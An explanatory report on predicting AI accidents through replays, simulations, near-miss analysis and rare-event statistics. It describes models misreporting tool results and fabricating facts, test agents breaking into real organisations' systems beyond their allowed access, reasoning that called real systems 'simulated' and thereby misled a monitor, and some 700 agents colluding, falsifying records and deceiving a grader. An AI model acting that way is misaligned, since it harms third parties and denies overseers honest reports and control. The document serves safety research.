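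Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports crash simulations using the version of its driving software then on the road. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it avoided 32 crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three did not change, because another car hit the software-driven car from behind.

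The perfect score is weaker evidence than the 39 responses, because people had started these crashes by running red lights, failing to yield or drifting out of their lanes, and Waymo designed its software not to do those things. Scanlon and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of crashes caused by people contains none of the crashes that only software would cause.

Other road users don't react in these replays, so the other driver continues on a fixed course even if the real driver braked. Scanlon and colleagues consider this a cautious assumption because real drivers often help avoid a crash by braking or swerving at the last moment. That is probably right for most of these cases, but people can also make things worse, such as by misreading what a driverless car is about to do. A driver who turned across the traffic may also have done so partly because of the oncoming car's speed. The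 replay makes the driver turn regardless, so it can't show whether the dangerous situation would have arisen at all.

The replays also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have hidden a pedestrian, and they assumed average sensor performance. The sensor assumption is worrying because overly clean sensor data hid the small model car's failures in simulation.

Another weakness was the comparison with the original drivers, some of whom were drunk or may have been distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) added a simulated driver who is always sober and looking at the danger. It used the 16 conflicts from the earlier simulations that called for emergency braking or steering. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and the attentive driver prevented 10. The difference is only two crashes, and Waymo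 built both drivers. The attentive driver also entered each conflict at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so the test compares only their emergency reactions.

Waymo's record on real roads has since become much stronger evidence than replays, because it includes other people's real reactions. Replays are now most useful for new versions of the software, which have not yet driven on real roads.

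### Forecasting a chatbot's behaviour from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has replayed ordinary conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers pick random messages from ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation only up to that message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same checker examines real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rate of bad replies there with the forecast.

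Each replay ends after one reply, so the researchers don't have to invent the user's reaction. They tried longer replays and saw no meaningful improvement. But a single reply may miss harm that builds up as a user and a chatbot influence each other. Replies that encouraged emotional dependence were about three times as common in real use of GPT-5.4 as forecast (32.1 per 100,000 replies against 10.6). Stopping after one reply could explain this gap, but so could other errors.

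The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They later made the replays more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. They made the forecasts for earlier releases retrospectively.

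#### Which way the rates moved

A developer will first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour is about to become more or less common. OpenAI usually tests this with hard prompts, selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Replay and hard prompts both covered nine kinds of misbehaviour across three changes of model, for a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

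The gap is narrower than those percentages suggest. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, and across all 27 comparisons replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Three of the hard prompts' six misses also concerned extremist content. No model had given an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they pointed in no direction at all. Without these three cases, the score is nine out of ten for replay and seven out of ten for the hard prompts. (It is still a fair criticism of a test that it can't detect any change.)

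The forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release were not clearly better than the hard prompts at predicting actual rates. Chance alone would produce an advantage that large about 13% of the time. For the later forecasts, that probability is about 5%, after the researchers corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse. They found the error only after seeing the results, so they don't treat the later result as confirmation.

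#### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 combinations of a kind of misbehaviour and a model release, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts, and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

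That assumption turned out to be hard to beat. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did badly where the rate had barely changed, winning three times out of nine, and well where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning eight times out of 11. This makes replay more useful than the average suggests, because last time's rate can never warn anyone of a change. Five of the 20 show how much the results varied:

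| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did best on the first row. Lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result, became three times as common, and replay predicted this increase almost exactly.

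The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking (the last row), in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on it would have expected a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

#### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the test environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues used extra replays to separate these two causes. They first replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after the release. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real one came from the environment. They then compared these replays with replays of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. Both sets used the same model and environment,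 so any difference in their rates came from the change in conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the software generating the replays differed from the software running ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, the forecasts for later models should be much better, which OpenAI can easily check. Any developer could also do a trial run by replaying a model it has already released and checking whether the replays reproduce its known rates.

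Environments are harder to copy when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each tool's response depends on files and websites that have changed since the original session. The researchers tested a way to simulate these responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used its coding agent, Codex. One model made up the tools' responses, and another, the judge, tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past responses and read-only access to the network. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still find differences, but the result is promising because tool-using agents are the systems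 most likely to delete a database.

#### Whether the model notices

Replays of real conversations gave a model few signs that it was being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests and mislabeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. Two measures of how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested or overseen were also within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real conversations.

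This is one of the strongest arguments for replay, but the check was slightly too easy because the researchers replayed GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a new model might detect that it didn't write them.

#### What a random sample misses

A random sample of conversations is likely to contain few, if any, catastrophic failures. If one occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

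The researchers also tested whether replay could reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated search of replays would have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the search.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. An independent tester could therefore make rough forecasts for any company's chatbot without its records, though nobody has yet shown how well this works for other companies' models.

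### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its test logs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

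An outside company, Irregular, supplied the tests. In each test, Claude was told to find information hidden on a practice machine and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 outside systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems.

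Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant logs for the search, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

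Searching logs can find incidents that the victims never noticed. However, a company's model was judging the conduct of that company's other models, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

#### A lucky stop

In its July report, Anthropic treated the incidents as mainly a failure in setting up the tests. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic took this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but warned that three incidents could not prove it.

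Replays weakened that reading. In September, Anthropic reported restarting the research model from the moment it had recognised a real company and letting it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, so the one outcome the investigators had seen was unusual. Given more actions, the model might have stopped more often. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning led it to continue at every opportunity, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

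Anthropic then changed the record. When the researchers replaced the real company with a made-up one, the model never stopped. It always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. Inserting a neutral sentence raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so some of the effect of such edits may come from the interruption itself.

#### Making the situation look more real

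Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. If this mistake alone explained its behaviour, better evidence should have changed what it did. Anthropic replayed the case from the point where the model was about to commit to its harmful plan, adding technical details suggesting that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%.

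Telling the model that the system was live on the public internet worked only when the statement was blunt. The model then dropped its original route every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier.

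Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Its reasoning already described the company as real, but it assumed that attacking the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the moment when it found the company's website:

| What Anthropic added to the record | Replays in which the model acted on the site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
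| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Most of the actions that remained after the notice were harmless, such as reading public pages. Telling Opus 4.7 that it had no permission did a lot to stop it, while making the situation look more real had little effect on either model. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now wants test prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts that may turn out to be wrong.

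These results depend on AI models that simulate other systems' responses and grade the outcomes. Each replay also begins with a long history of the model's earlier actions, some of them harmful, which may itself make the model more likely to continue. Anthropic trusts the differences between versions more than any single percentage, which seems right, since a grading error is likely to affect both versions similarly.

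#### Replaying the safeguards

A recorded attack can also test a safeguard without rerunning the model that carried it out. Anthropic gave the transcripts to one of its monitoring systems, which uses a Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had repeatedly described everything as simulated, which had apparently misled the monitor as well. This test is useful and costs little to run, and other companies could use it on any incident they have logged.

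#### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic also gave the recorded situations to newer models. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. But at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours on the network, Opus 5 almost never held back. Each replay covers only one step and places the model partway through a plan that it might never have started.

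Anthropic therefore rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and ran each model through it from the beginning. The simulation was harsher than the original because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, 22%, even though it had earlier attacked a real company in four runs, so a fairly low rate in this test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

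The newer models did harm only in runs where they had correctly described the situation as simulated, so their behaviour there doesn't show how they would act if they recognised a real target. Mythos 5 presents the opposite danger, because it called the real internet a simulation and carried on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement about a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic differ on whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

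#### What the earlier audits missed

Replays could not reveal some of the causes. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task is impossible within the rules. The company released the version without them, partly because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

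Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this severe. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and the largest gap in its monitoring was tests run by outside companies. It had also never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests and expects that other gaps remain.

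## Predicting accidents under conditions not yet seen

Anthropic could add the missing exercises only after real accidents showed what was missing. The next accidents will involve different models doing different work, and some will be of kinds nobody has recorded. How much the old cases help depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of novelty

Sometimes the same system is used in a new setting. Suppose the company starts selling its coding agent to hospitals. The databases, requests and staff are different, so the old rate of 0.03 deletions per thousand sessions is only a starting guess. Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies a lot from city to city. The obvious next step is live testing in hospitals, beginning with silent running. Old case studies can also suggest what to look for. If past deletions depended on a password the agent could reach, the company can check how hospitals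 store theirs before deploying the agent.

In other cases only the system is new, as when the company gives its existing customers a new model. Accident records and live failure rates describe the old model. Replay is most useful here, because testers can run the new model on recorded situations before any customer uses it. However, OpenAI's worst replay forecast was 21 times too low. Testers can also run both models through the same simulations.

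The hardest failure to predict is one of a kind that has never been recorded. Past counts don't include it, and investigators have no recording to replay. Testers can simulate it only if they have thought of it. Staff who monitor live use may catch it, but only after it has started, and only if they read unusual sessions as well as search for known failures.

Real accidents can combine all three. The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, a test with tens of thousands of agents, and a form of cooperation that seems to have had no public precedent.

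### Generalising from a sample or from a mechanism

Statistical generalisation means inferring something about a population from a sample of it. If a company checks 2,000 randomly chosen agent sessions and finds a fault in 40, it can infer that about 2% of all its sessions have the fault. Public accident records don't support this kind of inference because they are not random samples. Even a random sample supports it only for the population sampled, so a sample of this year's agents can't be generalised in this way to next year's.

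Analytic generalisation infers from a case a mechanism that should work wherever its conditions hold. Robert Yin, whose textbook *Case Study Research* first appeared in 1984, compares a case to an experiment. A physicist chooses an experiment to support a theory, rather than picking one at random from all possible experiments, and then checks whether the theory holds elsewhere. Yin recommends choosing further cases in the same way, some where the theory predicts the same result and some where it predicts a different one.

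Bent Flyvbjerg, in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), adds that a well-chosen case can support a broad conclusion on its own. One of his examples is a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It picked a single workplace that followed all the safety rules. If workers there had brain damage, workers at more careless firms probably did too. Similarly, if an agent with narrow permissions and a confirmation step still deletes a live database, companies with weaker safeguards are probably at risk too.

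A first attempt at a mechanism for the Hugging Face attack might include three conditions: many agents have tasks they can't complete honestly, they can all read and write in some shared place, and they believe a grader will look for cheating. If this mechanism is right, agents will organise to deceive the grader wherever these conditions hold. A bank with no connection to Hugging Face could use this prediction if it runs thousands of agents on one shared code store.

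The main objection is that investigators rarely know which conditions were needed for an accident, because the accident itself shows only which ones were present together. Ten candidate conditions, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, and the investigator has seen one. The obvious guess can also be wrong. Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation looked like a condition for its attack, but in Anthropic's replays, technical evidence against that belief barely changed how often it went ahead.

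Some conditions are hard to notice because they have never varied. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that a model's good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to different tools, incentives or monitoring. It is a perspective piece with no new measurements, but it makes a strong argument against generalising from safe cases. If a person has approved every important action so far, the record can't show how the agent behaves without approval. A mechanism inferred from a single accident is therefore best treated as a hypothesis until someone varies its conditions in a replay or simulation.

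### Learning from near misses and imagined histories

Organisations had this problem long before AI. An army may go decades without fighting a war but still has to prepare for one. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to learn when events are rare. One is to record more details of each event and consider several interpretations of it. The other is to simulate experience, using events that nearly happened and imagined histories.

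Aviation has few accidents to learn from. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1 rev2* (2022) recommends studying in detail how a rare event happened, instead of counting it as a single data point. It also warns that an industry will seldom learn anything if it learns only from rare events.

Near misses help mainly because they are more common than accidents. Suppose the coding agent comes close to deleting a live database 300 times a month and deletes one six times. If the danger rises by a fifth, near misses go from 300 to about 360, which is hard to explain by chance. Deletions go from six to about seven, too small an increase to notice.

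Near misses can predict accidents only if the two have similar causes and keep roughly the same ratio. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed that only chance separates a near miss from an accident. The assumption is doubtful for a system that changes often. A new model might start dangerous commands more often but also stop itself more reliably, in which case near misses would rise while accidental deletions fell.

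Tamuz also describes how the US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects near misses. Pilots report voluntarily and get limited protection from penalties in return. Analysts noticed from these reports that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. This warning came before the accidents, but it did not reach the right people at the regulator, which acted only after several had happened.

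Pooling the reports nationally helped, because one airline might have dismissed its own few cases as isolated. But the system removes the airlines' names to encourage reporting, so analysts can't use it to find a problem specific to one airline. AI companies would face the same trade-off if they shared near misses anonymously.

People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, which is evidence both that there was a danger and that it was avoided. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

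A study described by Georgetown University found that airlines learned from near misses mainly when these fell into a category already known to cause accidents. Airlines paid less attention to other near misses, which are the most likely to reveal a new kind of accident. The study uses Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off a runway in Burbank and through a metal fence in 2000, to illustrate a risky habit that people had come to accept.

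Imagined histories don't have this limit, but they are harder to check. People can widely agree on a vivid story that isn't true. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* distinguishes a lesson's validity (how well it helps people understand and predict) from its reliability (how widely and stably people share it). After the ferry *Estonia* sank in 1994, different groups drew different lessons, most of which were only partly valid and partly shared. The study treats such disagreement as useful because each group notices different aspects of the event. A company that asks only its own engineers to imagine the next accident will probably get a narrower set of stories than one that also asks customers and outside critics. The company can then simulate the most plausible stories.

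### The chance that the next accident is a new type

Nobody can list the types of accident that have never happened, but it is possible to estimate how likely the next accident is to be one of them. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

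Suppose a collection has 400 incidents, and 24 types of incident appear exactly once. The estimate is 24 ÷ 400, or 6%.

We can see why this works by removing one incident at random and checking whether its type appears among the other 399. The type will be missing only if the removed incident was its sole example, which is true of 24 of the 400 incidents, or 6%. The next incident should be of a new type about as often, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

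The estimate is imprecise because so few types appear only once. If another 15 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 2.5% to 9.5%.

The labels matter more than this range suggests. If the editors label incidents in so much detail that all 400 are unique, the estimate will be 100%, and if they use the single label "harm involving AI", it will be zero. The estimate therefore applies only to a particular set of categories, and coders who disagree about them will get different answers. It also covers only incidents that reach the collection.

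The method's most serious weakness is that it assumes the next incident will come from the same mix as the earlier ones. Suppose the 400 incidents all involve chatbots, but next year half of the incidents involve agents, and 30% of those are of new types. The true chance that an incident is of a new type is then 18% (half of 6% plus half of 30%), three times the 6% estimate. A company could use the method to judge how complete its list of failures is for its current model, but the estimate may be far too low once it releases a new one. The estimate also can't show how serious a new type of incident will be.

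### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A known failure can also be too rare to show up in a test. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a test without failures by measuring how close each run came to failing.

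A language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer once may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every test query by sampling many answers or by directly calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.

They then look at the riskiest queries and how their probabilities rise as the sample grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from shorter records, suggests that these extremes often follow a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

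score = −ln(−ln p)

For the riskiest queries, they expect a straight line:

ln(1 ÷ n) = a × score + b

Here, one query in n has a score at least that high, and a and b are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a much larger n. An invented example shows the effect:

| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
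| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The first two chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. A tester with 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answer, but she could still warn that some queries in wider use will be far more dangerous than those she tested.

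#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to get Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries and not just the riskiest, did worse. Underestimating the danger is usually the worse mistake in a safety test, and the simpler method did so in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

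The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so most of these errors probably involved very small probabilities, where even a large factor makes little practical difference.

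The main experiment measured the chance of one exact harmful answer. In a smaller and more realistic version, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term from the instructions. Predictions in this version were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5.

They also tested whether some standing instructions would lead a model to choose harmful options, such as avoiding being shut down, in multiple-choice questions. Using only tests in which the model had never favoured the harmful option, they forecast how often it would do so across a larger set of instructions. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. That is still a large error, but the forecasts may be good enough to decide whether a problem needs attention before release.

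#### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that queries in real use come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. A popular chatbot handles billions of queries, so a developer would have to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

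The tester also has to define the failure in advance. The method can suggest how often a model will give instructions for a poison, but it can't reveal a failure she never thought to measure. And if the test contains only ordinary queries, a line fitted to them may miss a small group of unusual queries that cause the same failure in a different way.

### Was the Hugging Face attack foreseeable?

The attack is a good test of how far earlier evidence could have helped, because much of it was relevant. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in tests. By March, Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* had described simulations in which agents started hacking without being told to. The agents looked for security flaws, gave themselves extra permissions and smuggled out secrets. Irregular's list of likely contributing factors included obstacles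 in the agents' way and feedback between multiple agents, both of which were present in July.

Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect that agents could carry out the attack. But many systems are capable of things they never do, so this evidence left open whether agents would attack a real company without being asked.

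The form of the attack was much harder to foresee. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong before joining METR's investigation, even though she knew the earlier record well and had read OpenAI's first announcement of the attack. She assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that reports of agents leaving notes for each other were probably garbled, and that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. She did not expect them to falsify their own records.

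She was also surprised by how much the agents helped one another. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, to gather information for the group. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little left to lose. Earlier cases of cheating had mostly involved single agents looking for ways to pass their own tests. Defense One (2026) quotes Cotra as calling the attack "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier incidents.

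The earlier evidence supported a broad prediction that agents would sometimes get around obstacles by hacking, but it gave much less reason to expect about 700 agents to do so together. A company that expected only individual agents to hack might have watched each one separately and missed the messages between them.

#### Warnings that look better afterwards

Hindsight bias may make even the broad prediction look stronger now than it did in June, because anyone searching for warnings today knows which ones to look for. Suppose researchers published 200 equally serious warnings in the spring, and three came true by the autumn. Someone who starts from those three accidents will find that all of them were predicted, even though only 1.5% of the warnings came true. Irregular's list of factors would also have fitted many accidents that never happened.

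OpenAI had better information than outsiders. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. This is stronger evidence that people inside OpenAI, at least, could have foreseen the attack. It still isn't conclusive, because we don't know how many similar signs had led to nothing.

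A fairer test would use forecasts made before the event. Researchers could list possible accidents, give each a probability and a deadline, and later score the whole list, including the accidents that did not happen. They could also try this on the July attack by using a language model whose training data ended before the attack. They would give it documents from before the attack and ask it for the probabilities of a mixture of real and invented accidents. The model's forecasts may differ from a person's, but hindsight would not affect them.

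In August 2026, Cotra forecast that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running covertly inside an AI company. She extrapolated from single agents cheating on tests to the July attack. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, especially when nobody has measured the distance between them. The forecast will also be hard to score, since finding no covert agents could mean either that there are none or that they are well hidden. But she made it before the outcome was known, so it is more informative than most claims that the attack was predictable.

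### Do live testing and simulation handle novelty better?

Live testing can catch failures that no one imagined, because real users and real websites produce situations that a tester would not. Users' complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, for example, revealed a problem that OpenAI had no test for. But a live test covers only present conditions, so a company can't use it to learn what will happen when its customers run ten times as many agents.

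Testers can simulate conditions not yet seen in use, and can give the agents wider permissions than any customer would yet allow. But they can only build the conditions they think of, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. They also can't test a model that nobody has trained yet.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that running many agents together can reveal behavior that a test's designers didn't imagine. It began inside a cybersecurity test that wasn't designed to study cooperation between agents, but they cooperated because OpenAI ran so many at once and left them a way to communicate. If, for example, one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a test with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a test with 20,000 has about an 86% chance.

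Extreme-value methods might help estimate how often an agent starts a board, if someone had thought to measure that. They would not show what hundreds of other agents do after finding the board, because the runs are no longer independent. A tester can learn that only by running the agents together for long enough and reading a random sample of transcripts for anything strange. The tester also needs a much better barrier around the test than OpenAI had in July, when it also meant to keep the agents isolated.
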